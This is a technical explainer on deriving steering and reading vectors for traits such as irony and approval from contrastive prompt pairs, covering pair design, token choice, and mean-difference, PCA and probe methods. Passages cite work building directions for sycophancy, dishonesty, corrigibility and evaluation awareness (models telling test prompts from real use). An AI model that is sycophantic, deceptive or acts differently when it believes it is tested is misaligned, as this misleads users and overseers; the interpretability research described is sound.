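# Extracting behavioural directions such as irony or approval from contrastive prompt pairs

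## What a direction in a language model's activations is

A language model computes which words are likely to come next in a text. In doing so, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that researchers can record and alter. A behavioural direction is a vector (an arrow in the space of these numbers) that researchers take to represent a trait such as irony or approval. They usually obtain it by running the model on pairs of texts that differ mainly in the trait and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They can then use the vector to score new text for the trait, or to make the model's output show more or less of it.

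### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), "cat" becomes token 1777. The model looks up that number in a table to get a vector, called the token's embedding.

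The embedding of "bank" is the same in a text about rivers and in a text about loans. The model adds context in its layers, which process the vector one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After "river", attention can shift the vector at "bank" towards the geographical sense. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

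A layer does not replace the vector it receives; it adds to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step from one layer to the next as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + feed-forward output of layer ℓ

where h_ℓ is the vector at one token position after layer ℓ. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have put out, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. It holds hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

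An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. A model with 48 layers therefore produces 480 activations for ten tokens, and anyone extracting a direction has to choose which to look at.

Most single entries in the list don't correspond to a concept such as irony. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives a toy example with two networks. The first gives "noun", "singular" and "animal" a separate entry each, so that "noun" is (1, 0, 0). The second spreads every concept over all three entries, so that "noun" is (0.5, −3, 2). The two networks can behave identically if there are no nonlinear steps. In the second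 network no single entry has a meaning, but each concept still has its own direction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that models store traits as directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as a sum:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the activation for a text x, each a is the direction of one feature, and each z measures how strongly the text has that feature. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, the terms for tennis, Djokovic and a decisive victory would be large, and nearly all the others would be zero.

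If irony is one more term in this sum, a contrastive pair can isolate its direction. When two texts are alike in everything except irony, subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels every shared term and leaves a multiple of the irony direction. Researchers first noticed this pattern in word embeddings, where, as *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts, the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen".

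There are reasons to expect training to make models store information in directions. Neural networks consist largely of linear operations, which handle directions easily. Most models also repeatedly rescale their activations, which Braun suggests may favour storing information in a vector's direction rather than its length. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, attribute the pattern to the training objective of predicting the next token, combined with a built-in tendency of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training.

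The idea that models represent features as directions is still a hypothesis, as Bartoszcze and colleagues stress. The weak form is that some features are approximately directions. The strong form is that all or nearly all of them are, which Braun judges almost certainly false. Days of the week and months are a standard counterexample because models arrange them in a circle, which takes two dimensions, so no single direction suffices for them, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, raise a different problem. A plain sum of concepts has no order, so the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same sum. Irony could have the same problem because it depends on how a remark relates to its situation, unless an earlier layer has already computed that relation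 and stored the result as a feature.

The weak form has better support. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied grammatical number with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. When they removed the "plural" features from a noun such as "men", the model then produced singular verbs. The matching "singular" features were less effective for controlling the verb. They found this in the very small model Pythia-70m and got similar results in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. This difference suggests that these models represent plural with its own features and singular as the absence of those features. Approval and disapproval, likewise, may not be opposite ends of one line.

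Peng and colleagues tested the hypothesis more broadly by checking whether sparse autoencoders of different sizes find the same features, as they should if a fixed set exists. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 directions also appeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 directions. This result is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove that such features exist. Both models in the test were also embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search and do not generate text.

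### Contrastive pairs, reading and steering

A contrastive pair is two inputs meant to differ in one trait and to match in everything else. A pair for irony might be:

- Ironic: "The train is two hours late. What superb service."
- Sincere: "The train is two hours late. What dreadful service."

And a pair for approval:

- Approving: "I read your plan, and I think you should go ahead with it."
- Disapproving: "I read your plan, and I think you should drop it."

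The prompts in a pair rarely match perfectly. The ironic remark above contains a word of praise and the sincere one contains a word of blame, so the difference between their activations reflects that contrast as well as the irony.

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and that the last token of the ironic text gave (5, 6) and the last token of the sincere text gave (2, 2). The difference is v = (3, 4), and its length |v| is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Researchers normally use many pairs and take either the average difference or the line along which the differences vary most, but one pair is enough to show both uses.

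Reading means projecting a new activation h onto the direction:

score = h · v / |v|

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A new text with activation (6, 3) scores (6×3 + 3×4) / 5 = 6, which is closer to the original ironic text's 7.8 than to the sincere text's 2.8. Another, with activation (4, −2), scores (12 − 8) / 5 = 0.8, which is lower than the sincere text's score. The score has no natural zero, so 0.8 does not mean "slightly ironic", and a cut-off between ironic and sincere has to come from texts whose labels are already known.

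Steering means adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Starting from (4, −2) with α = 0.5, the new activation is (4, −2) + (1.5, 2) = (5.5, 0), and its score is 3.3. The score rises by α|v| = 2.5 from any starting point, and the part of the activation at right angles to v does not change. These results follow from arithmetic, but whether the text becomes more ironic has to be tested, because all the later layers still process the altered activation.

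Both formulas also assume that the same v works for steering and reading. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often conflate. Linear representation is the claim that a feature contributes a fixed vector to the activation, which steering requires. Linear accessibility is the claim that a dot product with some vector recovers the feature's value, which reading requires. The two vectors can differ. If irony contributes (1, 0) to the activation and cheerfulness contributes (1, 1), then adding (1, 0) steers towards irony. But projecting onto (1, 0) gives a cheerful, sincere text the same score as an ironic text, 1. The vector (1, −1) reads irony correctly because its dot product is 1 with irony and 0 with cheerfulness.

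Overlaps of this kind are hard to avoid, because a model probably stores far more features than its activations have dimensions, and that many directions cannot all be perpendicular. Garg and colleagues proved that if a text has at most k active features, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with k² when features are read by dot product, but only with k when any decoding method is allowed. Even so, the number of features that fit can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Yao and colleagues use geometry to reach the same distinction between steering and reading vectors. The two follow different rules under a change of coordinates, so good results with one are not automatically evidence about the other.

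### Where the method came from

Earlier methods searched for steering vectors with gradient descent. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed them by subtraction instead. Their method, Activation Addition, needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the prompts to the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and record the activations entering a chosen layer. They subtract the second set from the first, multiply the difference by a coefficient, and add the result to the activations of the user's prompt. With this vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult.

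Most of the early tests used GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1,600 numbers in each activation. When Turner and colleagues added a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90% of the model's continuations contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without it. Counting wedding words is an easier test than judging tone, and GPT-2-XL is tiny by current standards. Braun later reviewed the evidence and found that steering often works on average, but the effect varies a good deal between inputs and on some of them is the opposite of the one intended.

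Turner, Thiergart and colleagues found in *Activation Addition*, an earlier version of the same work, that adding the first prompt's activations alone was less effective than also subtracting the second's. This fits the cancelling argument, since the activations for "Love" also contain whatever any short prompt would produce, and subtracting those for "Hate" removes much of that.

Later in 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues named the wider field in *Representation Engineering* and divided it into reading and control. To read a trait, they typically found a direction from 5 to 128 example texts, then scored new activations by their dot product with it. To control the trait, they added or subtracted the vector, or removed the activation's component along it. They warned that a direction that works well for reading a trait may not work for controlling it. They trusted a direction more when it worked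 for both, because a successful intervention gives causal evidence and a good score shows only a correlation. Other researchers use the terms activation engineering or activation steering. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, prefer the broader term "representation engineering" because changing a model's weights can also control its representations.

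### Why researchers want such directions

In their survey of more than 130 papers, Wehner and colleagues list practical advantages of these methods: they need few examples, add negligible computation while the model runs, and allow steering to be switched on or off, or changed in strength, for each request. Adding a vector requires no retraining and leaves the weights unchanged, but it does require access to the activations, so outsiders can do it only with models whose weights are public.

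Reading a direction is attractive because the activations might contain information that the model's output text leaves out. Zou and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across three sizes of Llama-2-Chat, a 2023 model, choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability was right 32.3% of the time on average. Choosing by projection onto a truthfulness direction was right between 56.8% and 60.7% of the time, depending on which examples were used to find the direction. About half of that gain did not require the activations, since prompting the models to rate how truthful each answer was raised accuracy to 47.2%.

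## How contrastive pairs are built

In the earlier example, the ironic remark about the late train contained a word of praise and the sincere one a word of blame. One way to avoid that mismatch is to keep the remark fixed and change the situation before it:

- Ironic: "The storm had flooded the street. Anna looked out and said: What lovely weather."
- Sincere: "The sun had dried the street. Anna looked out and said: What lovely weather."

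*An Eye-Tracking Investigation of Written Sarcasm Comprehension* defines irony as expressing one evaluation while implying a different one, and gives the example of praising the weather in pouring rain. A contrastive pair for irony can use the same remark about the weather in both texts and change only the first sentence, so any difference between the activations at "weather" must come from that sentence.

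### One remark in several situations

Psychologists use this design to study how people understand irony. In *Irony and Proverb Comprehension in Schizophrenia*, the remark "Oh brilliant, my favourite meal!" follows either a story in which Petra hates fish and her mother has cooked salmon, or one in which Katja loves spaghetti and gets plenty of it. The researchers balanced word count, grammatical complexity and word frequency across the stories. The 60 story frames in *What's behind a P600?* also keep the opening and closing sentences the same, so only a small part of the context changes.

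*Don't Get Me Wrong* uses 120 remarks such as "That's fantastic", each once after a pleasant event and once after a disappointing one. The disappointing event makes the remark ironic, so a direction extracted by subtracting the activations mixes irony with bad news. The weather pair has the same problem, because its ironic version involves a storm and its sincere version involves sunshine.

Irony that uses negative words can fix this. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) gives the example of telling an actor who has just won an award "what a bad actor you are!" With a remark of that kind, the weather pair becomes a set of four texts:

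| | "What lovely weather." | "What dreadful weather." |
|---|---|---|
| After a storm | ironic | sincere |
| After sunshine | sincere | ironic |

The two ironic texts together contain one storm, one sunny day, one "lovely" and one "dreadful", and so do the two sincere texts. If the effects of the weather and the adjectives on the activations add up, subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels them.

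This leaves a clash between remark and situation, which is still not quite irony. *A novel task to evaluate irony comprehension and its essential elements* places each of 14 statements in four contexts, which make it ironic, literal, unrelated to the situation, or a white lie. The unrelated and white-lie contexts suggest better negative examples. Suppose Anna says "What lovely weather" in the middle of the storm, first to a friend who is as wet as she is and then on the phone to her worried mother. The storm, the words and the clash are the same both times, but the first remark is ironic and the second is a white lie, because Anna means only her mother to believe it.

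Pairs can also keep the intended meaning fixed and change the wording. *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2021) draws on a collection by Peled and Reichart that pairs ironic tweets with non-ironic rephrasings. Both versions describe the same situation, but the word choice again differs.

### Asking about a text or assigning a role

Zou and colleagues put each text inside the same template. For irony, it would read "Consider the amount of irony in the following", then the text, then the unfinished sentence "The amount of irony is". They used a template because strong examples of a concept did not guarantee a clear response in the model's activations. By default they read the activation at the last token, where the model is about to complete the sentence.

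The activation can also be read at the concept word, but "irony" occurs twice in this template, and only the second occurrence can reflect the text. Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at the first "irony" is the same whatever text follows.

Zou and colleagues usually paired unlabelled texts at random instead of choosing a negative side. They found that the natural variation between texts was often enough to find a direction, although pairs that differed more in the concept gave more consistent results. They used labels only afterwards, to decide which end of the direction corresponded to more of the concept.

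For things a model does, such as lying, *Representation Engineering* keeps the text fixed and changes the instruction. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one. The same statement follows both prompts as the model's answer. The paper takes the activation at every token of the answer, on the grounds that the model has to be honest or dishonest each time it produces a token. A twenty-token answer therefore gives twenty differences between the two prompts.

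Asking a model a question and telling it to play a role may produce different directions. For morality, Zou and colleagues used both formats. They asked the model how acceptable an action was, which involves judging the action, and told it to play a highly moral or highly immoral person, which involves acting a part. Likewise, the direction for recognising irony in someone else's remark may differ from the one that makes the model's own remarks ironic. Role prompts for honesty also contain the word "honest" or "dishonest", and attention can copy information about that word into every later token.

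### Multiple-choice pairs

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses the most closely matched pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and two possible answers, labelled A and B, and differ only in the letter at the end. The researchers read the activation at that letter. In one question, the developers want the model to use more slang and ask whether it consents. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to let humans correct or change the model, the prompt ending in A is the positive example and the prompt ending in B is the negative one.

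"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" builds directions for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), using between 290 and 1,000 pairs for each. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of quirks in individual prompts, which would remain in a direction built from a single pair such as "Love" and "Hate".

Through attention, the activation at an answer letter such as A can take in the answer that the letter stands for, so it is a reasonable place to look for a trait. Panickssery and colleagues tested whether the letter affected the model's later output by having the model continue writing after it. The model typically justified the given answer, and after a sycophantic one it gave reasons for agreeing with the user even where it would normally disagree. The letter therefore commits the model to a position, but the activation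 there may also contain other information.

The difference within a pair certainly includes the letter itself, A or B. Plots of the activations along their two directions of greatest variation always showed one cluster for A and another for B. The activations separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers, and often suddenly. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, this separation was missing at layer 9 and visible at layer 10. In the earliest layers, then, the difference within a pair is mostly the difference between the two letters.

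Mixing up the answers removes this. Let t be the difference due to the trait and s the difference between A and B. A pair in which A is the positive answer gives t + s, and a pair in which B is positive gives t − s. If A is positive in a fraction p of the pairs, the average is

t + (2p − 1)s

With p = 0.5 the letters cancel. With p = 0.6, a fifth of the letter difference stays in the direction.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) moves the reading position one step further, to the closing parenthesis after the letter. The study uses 204 prompts to contrast those that look like tests with those that look like real use. Counting a fixed number of tokens from the end had often landed on padding or the end-of-text marker, so the researchers located the parenthesis separately for each model. The last token may be a different kind of token in different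 models, even when the visible text is the same.

### Letting the model write both sides

Picking a letter is very different from writing an ironic paragraph. In a third approach, the model writes the examples itself under opposed system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, did this for seven traits, including humorous versus serious and sycophantic versus candid. They wrote five versions of the instruction for each side. One sycophantic version begins "Agree with their opinions and tell them what they want to hear".

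The model answered 20 questions under both kinds of instruction. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Wu and Henriksson kept only the answers that scored at least 50 on both, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each one.

*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) adapts the same procedure, using 40 questions and sampling three answers of up to 1,000 tokens per question. Sampling several answers makes the result depend less on any single one.

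The filter is needed because models do not always follow the instruction. A model told to be evil may decline, and without the filter its refusal would count as an example of evil. But filtering can also undo the matching, because Wu and Henriksson average the positive and negative answers separately, and the two sides can end up with different questions. If the model declines to be evil on the most sensitive topics, those topics remain only on the good side, and the difference between the averages partly reflects topic. The filter also makes the result depend on the judge, since answers count as humorous if GPT-4.1-mini scores them as humorous.

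Even without filtering, the two answers in a pair share only the question and can differ in length, vocabulary and content. However, unlike multiple-choice prompts, these examples resemble the text the model will produce when someone steers it.

### Matched sentences

Researchers can also write both sides as ordinary sentences. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made 200 sentence pairs for each of the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness. In each pair, one sentence shows the high end of the trait and the other shows the low end, and the two match in length, topic and structure. The researchers read the activation at the last token of each sentence.

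Without this matching, the prompts in a pair can differ in more than the intended behaviour. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went". These prompts differ in formality, but also in medium and audience. They also ask for formal or informal writing rather than being examples of it. "Draft a professional email" is no more formal than many casual instructions, so a direction built from this pair may represent being asked to write formally rather than formality itself.

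The storm and sunshine stories used for irony are sentences that match except for two words. The approval prompts, "I think you should keep it" and "I think you should drop it", have the same length and the same last word.

### Automatic construction

Matching hundreds of pairs by hand is slow, and Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoLexSteer* that the pairs often still differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format or task framing. Their system automatically builds pairs for single words. To steer from "treasury" towards "bank", for example, the model has to guess a word in the positive prompt from the clues money, finance, teller and account. The clues in the negative prompt are money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues keep the subject the same, and neither prompt contains the answer. The system then reads the activation at the final token.

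GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words, and four filters reduce them to about 130:

1. A fixed set of rules removes lists that contain the answer or a near-synonym, lists with vague words such as "thing", and pairs that differ in length by more than two tokens.
2. GPT-4o checks the remaining pairs for problems such as a shared clue that fits only one of the words.
3. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, has to tell positive from negative lists with a score of at least 0.70. The score is the chance that it ranks a random positive list above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.
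4. The last filter merges near-duplicates.

The resulting directions did more than make one particular token more likely. On sentences that already led towards the target word, a judge model gave Llama-3.1-8B's continuations an average of 1.28 out of 2 when steered with the clue-based vector, compared with 0.43 for a vector made by subtracting the two words' embeddings. On unrelated sentences, where a low score is desirable, the clue-based vector scored 0.18. Wang and colleagues also applied the format to sycophancy, but had to choose the related words by hand.

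The probe filter may separate the lists because of any difference that the first two filters missed. It also discards pairs that the model does not separate, so the surviving pairs cannot be used to estimate how often a concept has a direction.

Text can also be optimised to reproduce the effect of an existing direction. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) searched for text to append to a prompt so that the activations would match those from adding a given vector. This worked almost perfectly for a vector that makes models answer in German. That vector came from ordinary contrastive pairs, which matched German questions and answers with their English counterparts.

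### Opposite, neutral or absent

As Braun notes, the negative example can show either the opposite of the trait or its absence. The choice changes what the direction means. Suppose that an activation has two numbers, the first for how favourable a reply is and the second for how strongly it takes a position:

- Approving, "You should keep it": (1, 1)
- Disapproving, "You should drop it": (−1, 1)
- Neutral, "I have read it": (0, 0)

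Suppose each reply has two coordinates, one for favourability and one for whether it expresses an opinion, so that an approving reply is (1, 1), a disapproving reply is (−1, 1) and a neutral reply is (0, 0). Subtracting the disapproving reply from the approving one gives (2, 0), which involves only favourability. Subtracting the neutral reply instead gives (1, 1), which also includes having an opinion. The disapproving reply's projection onto (1, 1) is zero, because −1 + 1 = 0, and so is the neutral reply's, so this direction can't distinguish disapproval from neutrality.

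Contrasting opposites, such as approval and disapproval, assumes that they lie on one line. Li and colleagues relied on this when they reversed the vector for the high end of a trait to steer towards the low end. If approval and disapproval are separate features, the difference vector combines the two, so adding it both strengthens approval and weakens disapproval, which may not be what someone wants.

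The easiest way to produce a negative prompt is to leave out the instruction that elicits the behaviour. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, took 400 general statements such as "Life is what you make of it" and asked for the model's thoughts on each. Half the prompts began with an extra instruction, for example to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, and half had none. The two halves therefore contain different statements, and the extra instruction moves every later token to a later position. They also differ in whether the model has a role to play at all. Giving the second half an equally long instruction to play an ordinary person would remove the differences in length and in having a role.

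The sincere version of an ironic remark serves as both the opposite of irony and its absence. A neutral text such as "The weather is changeable" would be a worse contrast to an ironic remark about "lovely" weather, because it also removes the enthusiasm.

Choosing a more extreme opposite to get a bigger difference in activations does not look worthwhile. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found almost no relation between the size of that difference and how well steering worked. However, it did not test several opposites for the same behaviour.

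### Which token to read

In the storm story, the first sentence already affects the activation at "What", but the remark doesn't explicitly clash with the storm until "lovely". Averaging activations over the whole text would mix a few tokens where irony can show with many where the only difference is storm or sunshine. Reading the activation at the end of the remark is better because the model has processed the whole remark by then.

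Most tokens of an ironic story are not ironic, but other traits are spread more evenly. Nearly every token of a German text, for example, is evidence that the text is German. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that averaging over all tokens works better than using the last token for changing the output language. The paper's explanation is that the last token is sensitive to its position and to punctuation.

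Wu and Henriksson computed three versions of each vector: one from the last token of the prompt, one averaged over the prompt, and one averaged over the answer. They used the third. At the last token of the prompt, the model has not yet generated anything, so the activation can reflect only how it has processed the instruction and what it is about to do. An average over the answer also reflects the text it has generated, including the subject matter.

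The choice of token can determine whether steering appears to work. Davarmanesh and colleagues kept their data and method fixed and compared four neighbouring tokens at the end of every prompt to Llama 3.1 8B. All four come from the template that separates the turns of a chat, not from the user's text. With the marker that opens the label of the assistant's turn, steering succeeded for 74.5% of the fears in their test and 72.5% of the moods. With the marker that closes the label, two tokens later, it succeeded for 10.3% of the fears and 99.0% of the moods.

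They then chose, at each layer, the token with the most attention to the extra instruction. This raised the average success rate over their 512 concepts to 78.2%, from 49.3% with the closing marker, which earlier work had used throughout. Choosing the token with the largest difference in activations helped less. They suspect that some of that difference came from the shifted positions, not the concept. A failure at one token is weak evidence that a model has no direction for a trait.

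Reading position also affects how easily a user's opinion can distort the score. Zou and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-Chat by adding to the prompt a random guess at the answer. On a task of picking the happier of two scenarios, the guess lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 79.2% to 67.8% when they read the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% when they read the word "happiness". The model prepares its answer at the last token, which may be why the guess had more effect there. The advantage of reading at the concept word was less consistent for "truthfulness", which the model splits into three tokens. On a set of science questions, the guess cut accuracy by 24.8% of its original value at the last token, by 23.6% at "ness" and by 8.8% at "ful".

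### Irony and approval in each format

Approval pairs reverse the design of the weather pair by keeping the user's plan fixed and changing the reply, because the reply expresses the approval. Varying the question's wording can still separate approval from particular words. "Yes" expresses approval of a plan after "Should I keep it?" and disapproval after "Should I drop it?", and "no" does the opposite. Using all four combinations cancels out "yes" and "no", just as the four weather texts cancel out "lovely" and "dreadful".

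The formats would turn the two traits into pairs like these:

| Format | Irony | Approval | Token to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a text | The storm story or the sunshine story, then "The amount of irony is" | An approving or disapproving reply, then "The amount of approval is" | "is", or the second mention of the trait |
| Role | An instruction to be ironic or sincere, then "What lovely weather." | An instruction to be approving or disapproving, then the same reply, "I have read your plan." | Every token of the remark or reply |
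| Multiple choice | "A storm is raging. What do you say?" with "What lovely weather" as A and "What dreadful weather" as B | "Should I carry out my plan?" with "Keep it" as A and "Drop it" as B | The final letter |
| Opposed system prompts | The model's own ironic and sincere comments on a storm | The model's own approving and disapproving comments on a plan | Average over the comment |
| Matched sentences | The same remark after the storm or the sunshine | "I think you should keep it" or "drop it" | The last token |

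In the multiple-choice version for irony, the ironic answer is also the cheerful one. Adding questions about sunny days, where the ironic answer is "What dreadful weather", would balance this. Swapping A and B in half the questions would make each letter the ironic answer equally often.

Different rows of the table may produce different directions. Braun built seven prompt formats from the same data and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The values ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the average steering effects were similar. Successful steering therefore does not show that a particular format has found the one direction for a trait.

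## How the activations are turned into one direction

Recording activations for N contrastive pairs at one layer and one token position gives N positive activations h₁⁺, …, h_N⁺ and N negative activations h₁⁻, …, h_N⁻. The difference for each pair is d_i = h_i⁺ − h_i⁻. These differences are never identical, so researchers need a rule to combine them into one vector. They usually take the average of the differences, the line along which the differences vary most, or the weights of a classifier trained to distinguish positive from negative activations. These rules can produce very different vectors from the same activations.

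### The mean difference

The mean difference is the simplest rule:

v = (1/N) Σ d_i = (1/N) Σ h_i⁺ − (1/N) Σ h_i⁻

The mean of the paired differences equals the difference between the positive and negative means, because the order of additions and subtractions doesn't change a sum. The mean difference therefore doesn't depend on which positive is paired with which negative. For example, if the positives are (4, 1) and (6, 5) and the negatives are (1, 0) and (3, 4), pairing them in that order makes both differences (3, 1). Swapping the negatives changes the differences to (1, −3) and (5, 5), but their average is still (3, 1).

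Pairing therefore helps the mean difference only by matching content between the two sets of prompts. If every question occurs once in each set, the questions' contributions cancel, and shuffling the pairs afterwards would not change that.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the mean difference is the best single vector for moving negative activations onto their positive partners, if "best" means the smallest average squared distance. Writing d̄ for the mean difference, any candidate v satisfies

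Σ |d_i − v|² = Σ |d_i − d̄|² + N |d̄ − v|²

The sum on the right does not involve v, and the last term is zero only when v = d̄.

This result concerns distances between activations, and a small distance does not guarantee the right behaviour. It also covers only negative activations, whereas people who steer usually add the vector to every input. Im and Li found that, on test questions where Llama 2 7B Chat already favoured the intended answer, adding the mean difference lowered the average probability of that answer for all seven behaviours they tested, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. The overall averages still improved because the gains on the other questions were larger.

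An average also gives long differences more weight. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2025) proposes dividing each difference by its length before adding the results. For the differences (10, 0) and (0, 1), the mean is (5, 0.5), while the sum of the rescaled differences is (1, 1). The paper derives this rule by assuming that the rescaled differences scatter around one central direction in a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions.

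### The first principal component

Principal component analysis finds the unit vector u along which a set of points varies most. Applied to the differences, it maximises

Σ ((d_i − d̄) · u)²

The formula subtracts the average from every point before measuring the variation, a step known as centring. This is harmless for most data, but with contrastive pairs the average is the mean difference, so centring removes what the pairs have in common.

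Suppose four pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 2) and (3, −2). In every pair the trait adds 3 to the first number, but the change in the second number varies. The mean difference is (3, 0). Ordinary principal component analysis first subtracts this mean, leaving (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 2) and (0, −2). It therefore returns (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the mean difference and captures only the variation between pairs.

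Zou and colleagues avoid this by flipping the sign of every other difference when they contrast two instructions, such as pretending to be honest or dishonest. The four differences become (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, 2) and (−3, 2), and their average is (0, 1.5). After centring they are (3, −0.5), (−3, −0.5), (3, 0.5) and (−3, 0.5). The squares of the first numbers now add up to 36 and those of the second numbers to 1, so the analysis returns (1, 0). Their random pairs of unlabelled texts need no flipping, because about half of those differences already point each way.

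How much disagreement survives the flipping depends on the order of the pairs. One can avoid this by including every difference with both signs, which a code comment in *train with library* describes as the approach of a package called steering-vectors. The average is then exactly zero, and the analysis in effect maximises

Σ (d_i · u)² = Σ ((d_i − d̄) · u)² + N (d̄ · u)²

The mean difference now affects the result, but so does the disagreement among the pairs. In the example, the squares of the first numbers sum to 36 and those of the second numbers to 10, so the result follows the mean difference. If the trait added only 1 to the first number, giving (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 2) and (1, −2), the sums would be 4 and 10, and the result would be (0, 1) again.

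Pairing also affects the result here, unlike with the mean difference. In the earlier example, swapping the negatives produced the differences (1, −3) and (5, 5). Ordinary principal component analysis returns the direction of (1, 2), which is how the two questions' activations differ. Including each difference with both signs gives about (0.64, 0.77), which is far from the mean difference, (0.95, 0.32) when scaled to length 1.

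A bug report on a public steering library shows how centring can go wrong unnoticed. The library is *repeng* (Vogel, 2024), which takes some of its code from Zou and colleagues. In *Two bugs in repeng*, bamdad describes building a vector for a single concept by keeping the positive prompt fixed, as in "Tell me about oceans.", and varying the word in the negative prompt. With a constant positive activation h⁺, each centred difference is

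(h⁺ − h_i⁻) − (h⁺ − average of h⁻) = −(h_i⁻ − average of h⁻)

When the positive prompt is the same in every pair, it has no effect on the extracted direction. bamdad reports that the direction matched the first principal component of the negative activations alone, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 at every layer. Directions extracted from two halves of the data had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 when using the mean difference. bamdad does not make these claims about the library's usual mode, in which the positive prompt also varies.

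The library uses scikit-learn's *PCA*, which centres its input, according to the documentation. Depending on the shape of the data, *PCA* may also use a randomised algorithm. This caused the other bug that bamdad reports, in which the same activations gave a slightly different vector on each run because the random seed wasn't fixed. For weak or abstract concepts, the similarity between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90.

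### The weight vector of a probe

A linear probe computes w · h + b for each activation and turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ. Training labels the positive activations y = 1 and the negative ones y = 0, and adjusts w and b to minimise

−(1/n) Σ [ y log σ(w · h + b) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w · h + b)) ]

where n is the number of activations. The vector w then serves as the direction.

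Training a probe by gradient descent initially gives a direction close to the mean difference. If w and b begin at zero, the probe gives every activation a probability of 0.5. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the first step then moves w along the average positive minus the average negative. Im and Li point out that later steps can move w far from this direction, especially with few examples. With thousands of numbers per activation and a few hundred examples, many vectors separate the positives from the negatives perfectly, and details such as the number of training steps affect which one training produces.

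Linear discriminant analysis, a related classifier that Braun also used, has a formula that makes the disagreement easier to see:

w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages of the two sides, and Σ_W is the covariance matrix, which measures how widely the activations scatter around their own side's average. If they scatter equally in all directions, w points the same way as the mean difference. Suppose the mean difference is (3, 1), the variance is 9 in the first number and 1 in the second, and the two numbers vary independently. Then w is proportional to (3/9, 1/1), or (1, 3). The first number differs more on average, but it is so noisy that the classifier gives the second three times the weight.

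The direction (1, 3) makes sense for reading a trait, but it is a poor choice for steering because adding it mostly changes the second number, which the trait itself changes only a little.

### How the three compare in practice

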